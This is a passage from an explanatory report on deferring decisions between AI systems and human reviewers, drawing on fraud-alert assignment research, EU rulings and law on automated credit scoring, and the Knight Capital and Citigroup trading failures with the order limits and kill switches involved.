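The function σ turns any number into a probability. β₀ and β₁ set the analyst's basic error rates, *s* is a weighted sum of the application's features and the alert model's score, and α sets how strongly *s* matters. Each analyst has different weights, so some rely heavily on the model's score, some use only a few features, and some are especially likely to refuse honest older applicants.

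Each analyst can take a limited number of cases from each batch, and in some tests half the team is absent. Alves and colleagues compared three policies within these limits. The simplest refused the highest-scoring 5% of each batch automatically, gave the next cases to analysts at random until they were full, and accepted the rest. The other two also refused the top 5%, but estimated the expected cost of giving case *i* to analyst *j*:

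cost(*i*, *j*) = *λ* · P(false alarm) + P(missed fraud)

One method assigned the cases in a batch one at a time, giving each to the analyst with the lowest cost who still had time. The other chose all the assignments together to minimise the total cost, which can make the total much lower. Suppose Ana and Ben can each take one case. The first case would cost 10 with Ana and 15 with Ben, and the second 20 with Ana and 60 with Ben. Assigning them one at a time gives Ana the first and Ben the second, for a total of 70. Swapping them reduces the total to 35.

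Yet the simplest policy had the lowest loss with a mixed team, at 746 to 768, compared with 765 to 789 for joint assignment, 773 to 790 for the case-by-case method and 918 for the model alone. Alves and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few frauds to show which analysts tended to miss them. Joint assignment had the lowest loss when the whole team relied on the model's score, used few features or was biased against older applicants, probably because such analysts are easier to predict. So the best policy depends on how predictable the analysts are, which a bank can learn only from its own team.

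None of the policies improved fairness much. When the model decided alone, honest applicants in one age group were about three times as likely to be refused as those in the other, and the gap was similar with a mixed team.

### DeCCaF

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, improved the estimates with a method called DeCCaF. It has three steps:

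1. A model estimates the chance that each alert is fraud.
2. A second model estimates the chance that each analyst would decide that alert correctly. It learns from the whole team's past decisions at once, so it needs only one analyst's decision per alert.
3. A solver assigns every alert in the batch to an analyst or the model, within each one's workload.

The method applies workload limits only in the third step, so a bank can change them daily without retraining anything. Training gives expensive mistakes more weight, but the solver, as written, adds up the resulting probabilities without multiplying each by the cost of a mistake on that alert. With *λ* at 0.057, a wrong decision costs about five times as much on average for an alert with a 30% chance of fraud as for one with a 1% chance. The solver counts both equally, so its assignment only approximately minimizes cost.

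The test used nine simulated analysts. Each row of the table shows the average cost per 100 alerts, with a missed fraud costing 1.

| Cost of a false alarm | Honest applications flagged | Refuse all | Model alone | Random assignment | Separate model per analyst | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.057 | 5% | 4.79 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.40 |
| 0.057 | 15% | 5.27 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
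| 0.0114 | 5% | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

In the first row, DeCCaF cut the cost by 15% compared with random assignment, the usual practice when a bank has no assignment system. In the third row, it beat random assignment in only 14 of 25 runs. Its estimates of which decisions analysts would get right were worse than guessing there, so it had little useful information for assigning cases.

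The comparison left out a policy that ranks alerts by the model's score, although that kind of policy had performed best on FiFAR a year earlier. It also required the model and each analyst to handle about a tenth of the alerts each. This was a good test of how well the method chose among analysts, but it provides little evidence of how many alerts need a human.

### When fraudsters change their behaviour

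Any such system learns from past fraud, but fraudsters adapt. The alert model in Pearson's (2024) thesis on Feedzai's methods, *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, caught 58.5% of frauds in the month used to tune it but only 50.9% over the following months. It also flagged slightly fewer honest applications in those later months, which explains part of the drop.

Pearson tried two remedies. One lowers the model's confidence on applications unlike those it trained on and moves its estimate for each analyst towards that analyst's average record. The other uses conformal prediction to choose between policies. If neither "fraud" nor "honest" is a plausible label for an application, it treats the case as unfamiliar and sends it straight to a human; otherwise, it uses ordinary learning to defer.

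To simulate changes in the data, Pearson distorted a fifth of the test alerts by adding random noise to numerical features and randomly changing categorical ones. Under the heaviest distortion, the cost per 100 alerts was 4.83 with switching, 5.48 with lowered confidence, 5.89 with ordinary learning to defer and 6.08 with random assignment. When Pearson distorted only the numerical features, switching (5.06) and ordinary learning to defer (5.07) performed about the same.

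Across 500 scenarios, learning to defer usually beat simply sending unfamiliar cases to humans when distortion was mild and reviewers had plenty of time. Under heavier distortion, the simpler approach did better about 78% of the time. In a journal article with the same title, Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) conclude that a system should switch policies according to its uncertainty.

That is sensible advice, but the test is easier than detecting real fraud in two ways. First, random noise makes an application look strange, which is what these methods detect, whereas a competent fraudster tries to look like an ordinary customer. Second, the simulated analysts' decisions start from the correct answer, so distorting an application can make them stricter or more lenient but can't make them worse at telling fraudulent applications from honest ones. The simulation therefore assumes that humans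 cope well with unfamiliar fraud, but whether they do is the main thing a bank would want to know.

### When reviewers' skill drifts

Reviewers' accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammogram-reading study in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.7% by late morning. An ordinary deferral rule uses one average accuracy for the whole day, so it sends tired reviewers too many cases and fresh ones too few.

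Mou and colleagues added a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one case to the next, to the part of the system that decides when to defer. The network's inputs are the current case and whether the reviewer's last checked decision was right. The system can observe whether the reviewer was right only on cases it defers, so between deferrals it keeps the last known result.

The researchers tested the method on image sorting, using simulated reviewers whose accuracy over a session was modelled on that of three real people. Accuracy was 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points higher than with an ordinary deferral rule. When the researchers replayed the three people's actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last was too small to distinguish from chance. The method also did better on chest X-rays and hateful tweets, but those tests used simulated reviewers,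 and for the X-rays the researchers exaggerated the drift to make the methods easier to compare.

Withholding feedback entirely lowered performance by at most 0.36 points, because the network had already learned how accuracy usually changes over a session. This is encouraging for banks, which may not learn for weeks that an account they opened was fraudulent and may never learn whether a refused applicant was honest. Without feedback, a bank could still plan around a predictable afternoon slump in reviewers' accuracy, but it would struggle to notice an unexpected one, which is when feedback helped most in the experiments.

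A system needs fresh data to detect slower changes, such as an analyst learning to recognise a new scam. If it has stopped sending cases to an analyst, it can't detect that the analyst has improved. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen alerts. This would also make performance reviews fairer, since a system like DeCCaF may give the best analysts the hardest cases, which makes them look worse. Mou and colleagues warn that managers could use records of correctness to monitor individual workers, and want those records used only for deferral.

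### When the queue grows

A fixed workload limit treats a reviewer as either available or full. In practice cases wait, and each new one can delay those behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* includes this delay in the cost of deferring. Suppose *b* cases are already waiting and a reviewer finishes one in each round with probability *μ*. If no more cases arrive, deferring one more costs:

*c*_review + *c*_wait · (*b* + 1 − *μ*) / *μ*

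The fraction is the average number of rounds the new case will wait. With the costs from the paper's experiments (1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each round of waiting) and *μ* at 0.35, the rule works out as follows:

| Cases already waiting | Cost of deferring | Defer if the AI's chance of being right is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 4 | 0.65 | 35% |
| 7 | 0.91 | 9% |

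If more cases keep arriving, deferring costs even more, because later ones also have to wait longer.

The system must also learn how often the AI is right at each level of confidence, but it can check the AI only on the cases it defers, after a reviewer has reached them. If the AI happens to be right on the first few, the system could overestimate its accuracy, stop deferring similar cases, and never get the reviews that would correct the estimate. The paper's algorithm therefore uses a deliberately low estimate of the AI's accuracy until it has enough reviews.

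The researchers tested the algorithm on mathematics and medical exam questions, measuring its extra loss compared with a policy that knew the AI's accuracy from the start. One version had the lowest extra loss in all six tests. On the medical questions, where the AI's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy, a policy that treated that confidence as accurate had 20 to 65 times as much extra loss.

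The method assumes that reviewers are always right, so a bank would need to add the cost of their mistakes to the calculation. It also doesn't account for fraudsters who exploit the rule. A fraud ring that knew of it could flood the bank with suspicious applications, lengthening the queue and pushing more decisions onto the model. A hard limit would help, such as holding every application above a certain risk until a reviewer is free, however long the queue.

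### What simulated reviewers can establish

Feedzai (2025) has since released OpenL2D, a tool for making simulated analysts with adjustable habits. The FF News version of the announcement describes FiFAR as containing predictions from 50 simulated analysts on 30,000 "real-world financial cases", but the cases are also synthetic.

Researchers can use simulated analysts to find out whether a method respects workload limits, how much data it needs and when it fails. If a method can't learn the habits of simulated analysts who follow a fixed formula, it will probably struggle with real ones. Success is harder to interpret because the researchers chose the formula.

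FiFAR's formula cannot simulate specialists, such as an analyst who is unusually good at spotting stolen identities. Because *s* has opposite signs in the formula's two lines, it changes how suspicious an analyst is but not how well the analyst tells fraudulent applications from honest ones. If two applications have identical features but only one is fraudulent, a given analyst's odds of refusing them always differ by the same factor, whatever those features are. Matching cases to specialists is one of the main reasons to have an assignment system, so the simulations may understate its value. They may also overstate it, since real analysts' mistakes could be much harder to predict.

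Studies using real bank data have mostly addressed questions other than which reviewer should get a case. Jensen, Ferwerda and colleagues (2023), in *A synthetic data set to benchmark anti-money laundering methods*, built 20,000 synthetic alerts from the records of Spar Nord, a Danish bank, and found signs that results on them carry over to the real world. FiFAR's analysts have no such link to real people's decisions. Pereira, in *Evaluating Transfer Learning Methods on Real-World Data Streams*, used confidential card-payment records to test how fraud models perform over time, which is relevant to changing fraud but not to choosing a reviewer.

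Banks that assign alerts to analysts at random may already have better evidence than any simulation, because their past records amount to a randomised experiment on who should review which alerts. In a team of nine, the analyst who reviewed an alert will be the one a new policy would have picked about one time in nine, so 27,000 past alerts would include about 3,000 matches. These records also avoid the two worst problems of the sepsis records, because each alert involves only one decision and random assignment rules out hidden reasons for who got which case.

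The bank would still have to find out which refused applicants were honest, perhaps by investigating a random sample of them. It would also have to assume that analysts work just as well when the system chooses their cases. It could test this assumption with a trial that assigns some batches of alerts by the new policy and others at random, and compares missed fraud, false alarms and waiting times.

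## Credit scoring: when the law requires a human decision

A bank can largely choose which fraud alerts its analysts check, but European law restricts automated loan decisions. If a computer rejects an application, the applicant can often demand that a person review the decision, which is a form of escalation.

### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores consumers for banks and other businesses. The score is an estimated probability that someone will, for example, repay a loan, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. After SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about a woman known in court papers as OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she said were wrong.

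SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method. It said the factors and their weights were a trade secret, and that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a German court, which asked the EU's highest court whether calculating a score could itself count as a decision.

The question matters because of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) broke this into three conditions and found that a score like SCHUFA's could meet all of them:

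- There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include the result of a calculation.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software produced the score without human involvement.
- The effect must be significant. The German court had found that when a consumer applied for a loan, a low score led the bank to refuse in almost all cases.

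The court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score. The bank might have to explain its refusal but couldn't, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates scores. The applicant would have no way to find out why she was refused.

A credit score that lenders rely on heavily is an automated decision, and Article 22 prohibits it, whether or not the applicant objects, unless an exception applies. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by national or EU law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company relying on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

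As MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains, the German court still had to establish after the ruling whether the score had played a determining role in the decision to refuse OQ and whether an exception applied. The court already had serious doubts about the obvious candidate for an exception, a German statute that regulates how businesses use scores but not how agencies create them.

Under the ruling, a deferral policy needs more than a human signature. Suppose loan officers receive 1,000 applications with low scores and refuse 990. The deferral rate is formally 100%, but the score may have determined nearly every outcome. The 99% agreement doesn't prove this, since the officers might have studied each file and reached the same conclusion. The court set no percentage, so a lender would need other evidence that its officers really decide.

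### Explanations and reviews

In a second case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract that would have cost only €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give the customer meaningful information about the logic involved, and the question of what it had to provide went to the EU court.

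According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, the company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm doesn't meet this standard. One suitable approach is to say how far different data would have changed the result, for example that the customer would have passed without one unpaid bill.

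The judgment also weakens the trade-secret defence that SCHUFA had used. A company that wants to keep information secret must show it to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. National law can't automatically deny access because a trade secret is at stake.

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive goes further than Article 22. The European Parliament's summary says consumers should be able to obtain human intervention whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing, so they don't have to show that a machine decided alone. Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II* says this right includes a clear explanation, a chance to respond, and a review of both the assessment and the lending decision. Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Consumer Credit Directive including data protection measures* gives 20 November 2026 as the implementation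 date. Because the law is a directive, consumers rely on the national laws that put it into effect.

The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package to simplify digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among national governments then appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

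In the United States, the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal, whether a person or a program made the decision. The Act doesn't give the applicant a general right to have a person reconsider the decision.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, though it exempts those that detect financial fraud. High-risk systems must meet the requirements for human oversight in the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the current legal text. The company that supplies a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

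- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt

The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But for credit, Article 14 doesn't require a person to decide each application or check each refusal, so a lender could comply while its system decides most applications, provided that trained staff can monitor and overrule it. Whether an applicant gets a human review depends on the GDPR and the credit directive.

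Article 14 doesn't bind credit scorers yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed it because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 as the date for credit scoring and the other uses in the same annex.

Even then, systems already on the market will be exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a type and model of system, so a supplier could keep selling the same product to new banks after the deadline without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but most lenders are private. Banks update their scoring models regularly, so how long a system stays exempt will depend on which updates count as significant.

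### Nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid

None of these rules depends on evidence that human reviewers make better credit decisions than a model, and such evidence is hard to get. A lender learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them, so refused applicants have no repayment record. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, because outcomes are recorded only for cases that earlier decision-makers treated in a certain way. The sepsis records at least showed whether every patient lived or died under the treatment they received.

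Suppose 1,000 people apply, loan officers approve 600, and 540 of those repay, a repayment rate of 90%. If the lender had approved everyone, the rate would have been between 54%, if none of the 400 refused applicants had repaid, and 94%, if all of them had. A bigger database wouldn't narrow this range, which would be the same for a million applicants in the same proportions.

The officers' accuracy is just as uncertain. A decision was correct if the officer approved someone who would repay or refused someone who wouldn't. By that measure, the officers were right 94% of the time if none of the refused applicants would have repaid, but only 54% of the time if all of them would have. The expected-loss rule requires the error rates of both the human and the AI, and we can't calculate either from these records for the applicants whom officers refused.

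This makes it difficult to compare a deferral policy with past lending. Imagine a policy under which a model and its human reviewers also approve 600 people, of whom past officers had approved 500:

| | Past lending | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to people past officers approved | 600, of which 540 repaid | 500, of which 460 repaid |
| Loans to people past officers refused | None | 100, of which 0 to 100 would repay |
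| Repayment rate | 90% | 76.7% to 93.3% |

The new policy does better only if more than 80 of the 100 newly approved people would repay, and lenders can't tell from the records whether they would. Lenders often assume that refused applicants would repay as often as borrowers with similar files. This assumption fails if officers based their decisions on something missing from the file, such as a convincing explanation for a missed payment. The same kind of hidden confounding affects sepsis records.

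A policy that only refuses more people is much easier to test. If the policy approved only the 500, the lender would know that 460 of them repaid and that the policy would have turned away 80 good customers and 20 bad ones. But the legal right to a review exists mainly to help people who have been refused, and the lender has no repayment records for them.

A high repayment rate among successful appeals doesn't show that the reviewer has good judgement. Suppose that 100 refused applicants ask for a review, the reviewer approves 20, and 18 of them repay. If 90 of the 100 would have repaid, choosing 20 at random would have produced the same 90% repayment rate on average, and the reviewer turned away 72 people who would have repaid.

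### Recovering some of the missing outcomes

Differences between officers can help a lender estimate what share of applicants would repay if it approved everyone. Suppose a strict officer and a lenient one each handle 1,000 randomly assigned applications. The strict officer approves 600, of whom 540 repay, and the lenient one approves 800, of whom 700 repay. The lenient officer's records put the share between 70% and 90%, a narrower range than the strict officer's records give.

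They also allow a fair test of a model. The lender knows what happened to all 800 of the lenient officer's borrowers, so it can have the model reject the 200 it scores as riskiest. If 560 of the remaining 600 repaid, the model would have approved as many loans as the strict officer, with 20 fewer defaults. To test a deferral policy this way, the lender would also need human decisions on the deferred files, which it could get by asking other officers to judge them without knowing the outcomes.

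The comparison works only if the two officers see similar applicants. If the lenient one works in a richer area, the extra repayments may be unrelated to judgement. The comparison also provides no information about the 200 people whom even the lenient officer refused.

A small randomised trial can include those people. Suppose the lender lends to 40 of the 400 refused applicants, chosen by lottery, and 26 repay. That suggests about 65% of the refused group would have repaid, or 80% of all applicants. Because chance alone decides who gets these loans, hidden confounding isn't a problem. The uncertainty is large with so few loans, but the plausible range for all applicants shrinks from 54–94% to roughly 74–86%.

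The lender can also use the lottery to test human review. Reviewers would record a verdict on every refused applicant before the draw, and the lender would later compare those verdicts with whether the winners repaid. The test would need several hundred winners to detect a modest difference in accuracy between the reviewers and the model.

In this example, random lending leads to 14 defaults, which cost the lender money and can leave borrowers in serious debt. A lender could keep the loans small or exclude the riskiest applicants, but then the results might not apply to larger loans and wouldn't cover the applicants it excluded.

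The third approach, which needs no extra lending, is Palomba and colleagues' comparison of cases just above and just below the deferral threshold. The system gives each case a score *k* for how much better a human is likely to do, and defers when *k* reaches a threshold *κ*. Let *T* be 1 if the final decision is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The effect of deferring at the threshold is:

effect = (average *T* just above *κ*) − (average *T* just below *κ*)

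Two applicants whose scores are 0.499 and 0.501 should be nearly identical, but with *κ* at 0.5 the model decides the first case and a human the second. If nothing else changes abruptly at that point, any jump in accuracy there is due to deferral. This assumption would fail if, for example, staff adjusted favoured customers' scores to put them just above the threshold, which might show up as an unusual number of cases there. Another check is to look for jumps at scores where there is no threshold, which would suggest that the method is picking up something other than deferral.

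The framework assumes that the correct answer is known for every case, which isn't true of refused applicants. But a lender can measure something it does observe for everyone, such as how many loans are repaid and how many default per 100 applicants. Suppose the results near the threshold are:

| Per 100 applicants | Approved | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below (model decides) | 50 | 45 | 5 |
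| Just above (human decides) | 60 | 53 | 7 |

Human review produces eight more repaid loans and two more defaults, so the lender gains if a default costs it less than the profit on four good loans. The lender can work this out without knowing whether the refused applicants would have repaid. The result still doesn't show how many good applicants the model or the human reviewers turned away, and it applies only to borderline cases, not to applicants with very low scores whom the model refuses with great confidence.

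The same measure would work in a full trial that randomly assigned applicants to the new policy or the old one. Such a trial would cover applicants at every score and is the most direct way to compare the policies' effects on loans and defaults.

### How deferral can move bias to the reviewer

All of these tests can give a misleading average if a policy treats groups differently. Deferring to a person doesn't by itself remove a model's bias, and in Mozannar and Sontag's experiment on offensive tweets, deferral widened the gap between groups.

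One reason is that systems defer a larger share of cases from some groups than from others. A credit model is often least certain about people with short credit histories, such as young adults and recent immigrants. Suppose it defers 10% of applicants in one group and 40% in another, and reviewers wrongly refuse five more people per 100 deferred cases than the model would. The reviewers would wrongly refuse an extra five people per 1,000 applicants in the first group and 20 in the second, even if they treated every file the same way.

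Uneven deferral may also change how well reviewers judge cases. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) began by examining which cases three methods defer. In a set of chest X-rays where about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung, the methods deferred 38% to 48% of the positive cases while deferring 10% of all cases.

The researchers then asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. One group saw 50% smooth galaxies, another 90% and the last 10%. People correctly identified smooth galaxies 72% of the time when the mix was even, 62% when most were smooth and 79% when few were. They were also worse at identifying galaxies that were not smooth when those were the majority.

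Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. People in the uneven groups were more likely to be wrong when they switched answers after a long run. Their explanation is tentative because it comes from an exploratory analysis.

If the effect carries over to lending, reviewers could misjudge whichever kind of applicant the model sends them most. Testing a deferral policy on reviewers' old decisions would not reveal this, because those decisions came from a different mix of cases. The evidence is indirect, though, because the participants were not experts, nobody told them whether they were right, and the experiment didn't involve race, sex or age. The mix may also be less extreme in lending. If 10% of applicants would default and the model defers 40% of those but only 10% of applicants overall,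 future defaulters would make up 40% of the reviewers' queue, not 90%. Warning reviewers that the mix may be uneven, as the researchers suggest, would be an easy precaution.

### The case for a right to review, and the case against

The best practical argument for human review is that a refused applicant may have information the model lacks. OQ said that some of SCHUFA's data about her were wrong. If an applicant says that a debt belongs to someone else with the same name, a reviewer can check for an error the model couldn't detect. Nalisnick and colleagues showed that a human needs extra information to beat the AI's best possible prediction, and the applicant's right to respond can supply it. The 2025 ruling makes responding easier, because people can dispute a fact only if they know the lender used it.

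Correcting such errors also avoids the problem of selective labels, because a lender can confirm that a debt was recorded against the wrong person without knowing whether the right person would have repaid.

Another argument for human review is fairness. The Court of Justice of the European Union described Article 22 as protection against particular risks of automated processing, including discrimination. On this view, people should be able to challenge an important decision about them even if reviewers are no more accurate than the model on average, since a lower overall default rate does not help someone whom the bank refused because of another person's debt.

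Critics respond that the review can be a formality. A reviewer may have two minutes, the same file as the model and a manager who questions every reversal. The refused applicant then gets the same answer, and the lender can say a person considered the case. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, a commentator named Walter complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea". Article 14 requires suppliers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but it sets no standard for how many errors they must catch. The mammogram experiments suggest that even experienced readers can miss errors they would have caught without the AI.

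*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours a proposal by the researcher Green to move from human to institutional oversight. An institution would have to justify and evaluate its AI system, then submit it for democratic review and approval. This would put the burden of proof on the institution instead of on each reviewer. Institutional oversight is also better suited to finding patterns, such as a model that underrates one group. It wouldn't help OQ get a wrong entry corrected, so it seems better as an addition to individual review than as a replacement.

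The criticism is strongest where nobody checks whether reviews change anything. The share of refusals that reviewers reverse is a poor measure, since a low rate could mean that the model is good or that the reviewers are passive. A lender or regulator could instead add test files to the queue with known mistakes, such as an income with a missing digit or a debt the applicant has already paid. It could show the model's score to some reviewers and hide it from others, then count how many mistakes each group corrects. If reviewers who see the score miss many more mistakes, the lender could hide it until they have recorded their own decision.

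## Automated trading: order limits, warnings and stop switches

A trading program can send thousands of orders in the time it takes someone to read one, so no firm can have a person approve each order. Instead, the firm sets limits in advance on how much the program may trade, and people step in when the program reaches a limit or something looks wrong.

Trading firms combine hard limits, which a trader can't override, with warnings and stop switches. A warning, which banks call a soft limit or soft block, appears on the trader's screen, and the trader can dismiss it and carry on. A stop switch, or kill switch, cancels a system's open orders and prevents it from sending more.

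Expensive failures at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022 show how differently order limits, warnings and stop switches work in practice. They also show what stops a fast system that is doing the wrong thing. Because both involved conventional algorithms that followed fixed instructions, they are not evidence of how well an AI trades.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, traces the failure to a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the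 counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. Before the market opened on 1 August, Knight received 212 customer orders with that signal. When trading began, the signal set off Power Peg on the eighth server, which sent out small orders for each customer order it handled and, without the counter to stop it, kept sending them.

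In about 45 minutes the router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million.

| Control | What happened on 1 August |
|---|---|
| Automatic e-mails mentioning "Power Peg disabled" | The system sent 97 before the market opened, and nobody acted on them |
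| $2 million limit on the account that collected the unexplained shares | The account passed its limit, but nothing connected the limit to the router |
| Cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price | It didn't cover these orders, which had arrived before the market opened |
| Screen showing the firm's positions | Senior staff saw the positions growing, but the screen ran late, showed no limits and gave no alerts |
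| Check that orders leaving the router matched those entering it | Missing |
| Firm-wide limit that blocked further orders | Missing |
| Instructions for when to disconnect a faulty system | Missing |

The $2 million limit was the most useful control Knight had, but nothing enforced it. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so enforcing the limit would have stopped the router almost at once. Even a $100 million limit would have stopped it in about 40 seconds. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in another part of the firm.

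Staff were watching throughout, but they made the problem worse. While the router was still trading, they tried to find the fault and removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too. People who act as a fallback need instructions to stop the system before they look for the cause, because a few minutes of missed trading would have cost Knight far less than a few more minutes of erroneous trading.

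Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called it the agency's first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### Citigroup, May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

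The trader did check the total. But a data feed was down, and the program had replaced the missing index price with −1, so the box the trader looked at showed −58,000,000. Other boxes on the same screen showed the true value.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, makes it possible to follow the order through the bank's controls:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
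| Order as entered | 349 | $444bn |
| Blocked by hard limits | 58 | $248bn |
| Stopped by warnings | 0 | $0 |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| Suspended automatically during trading | 242 | $163bn |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Sold before then | Parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

Selling began just before 8:57. Within five minutes an index of European shares had fallen about 4%. The trader noticed the error at 9:07 while checking the desk's overall risk, and cancelled the order at 9:10 after several attempts. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two British regulators fined it about £62 million in total.

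The team that normally watched such orders was on leave. Within seconds, the desk covering for it received 284 alerts about oversized orders, but didn't pass them on. As the market fell, the desk's staff phoned other desks and read the news to find out why. A second monitoring team's software filtered out most of the alerts. That team e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

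### Why the warnings failed and the hard limits worked

The order triggered 711 messages in one pop-up window, which showed 18 at a time. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of them reported hard limits and the rest were warnings. The trader dismissed all the warnings with one click, without scrolling through them. The most important warning, at the bottom of the list, was supposed to give the total value of the order but displayed only a notice that the total could not be found. A final window showed the remaining total, $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

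A warning is a form of deferral, but this one left the decision to the person who had made the mistake and still believed the order was for $58 million. Traders were also used to seeing the pop-up. After a smaller incident in 2020, one told the bank that it often appeared because of routine data problems. That same year, internal reviewers found that managers weren't monitoring how often traders overrode warnings.

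The hard limits blocked more than half the order, regardless of what the trader believed. They let the rest through because they applied to each company's shares separately. An order covering 349 companies could have reached almost $700 billion without breaching the limit of $2 billion per company. Citigroup's New York desk, which had used a hard limit on an order's total value since 2013, had set it at $4 billion. The same limit in London would have cancelled the whole order.

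Citigroup added the $4 billion limit within two weeks and cut its limit per company to $250 million. But $4 billion is still about 69 times what the trader meant to sell. A desk that sometimes places very large orders needs a high limit, so hard limits catch absurdly large mistakes much better than ordinary mistakes. Warnings are still useful for large orders below the limit, but they would work better if a second person had to approve the override and if the first line of the warning showed the order's total.

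Hard limits also need protection from unapproved changes and software bugs. On another Citigroup system, traders changed the maximum order size about 985 times in just over a year without the required approval. In January 2021, the business asked engineers to switch off checks that another system already performed, and a bug also disabled the control on duplicate orders. That May, the system generated more than a million orders for one company's shares, at about 600 a second. An exchange noticed the problem first, and staff then stopped the system.

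### The rules in force

In the United States, the main rule is SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires any broker with access to an exchange to have controls that reject:

- orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital limit
- orders whose price or size looks like a mistake, whether singly or over a short period
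- orders that appear to be duplicates

The broker must keep these financial controls under its direct and exclusive control, so a customer can't run them or switch them off. It must review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply. The rule lets the broker set the size of each limit.

RTS 6, the EU's detailed standards for algorithmic trading, requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a system sends. The UK kept a version of these standards after leaving the EU. According to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, trading firms must also test their algorithms with each trading venue, simulate extreme market conditions, and have a kill switch that can immediately withdraw any order that hasn't yet traded. The PRA's rules require trading systems to have suitable limits and to prevent mistaken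 orders.

Exchanges provide a last layer of protection. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close, US exchanges normally halt all share trading for 15 minutes. They do so again at 13%, and at 20% they close for the day. European exchanges pause trading in individual securities instead. Market-wide halts protect against panic but offer little protection against one firm's error. Knight was buying some stocks and selling others in similar amounts, so its trades would not be expected to push the whole index down by 7%. The fall in Europe during Citigroup's error would also have been too small to trigger a halt at 7%.

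None of these controls depends on how a system chose its orders. A hard limit compares the size of an order with a number, so it works the same way whether the order came from a trader's typing error, old code or a language model that misread a news story. The American rule covers access by "a customer or any other person", and the broker remains responsible if that customer uses an AI agent. Similarly, the FCA says it doesn't plan extra regulations for AI because existing frameworks already cover many of the risks.

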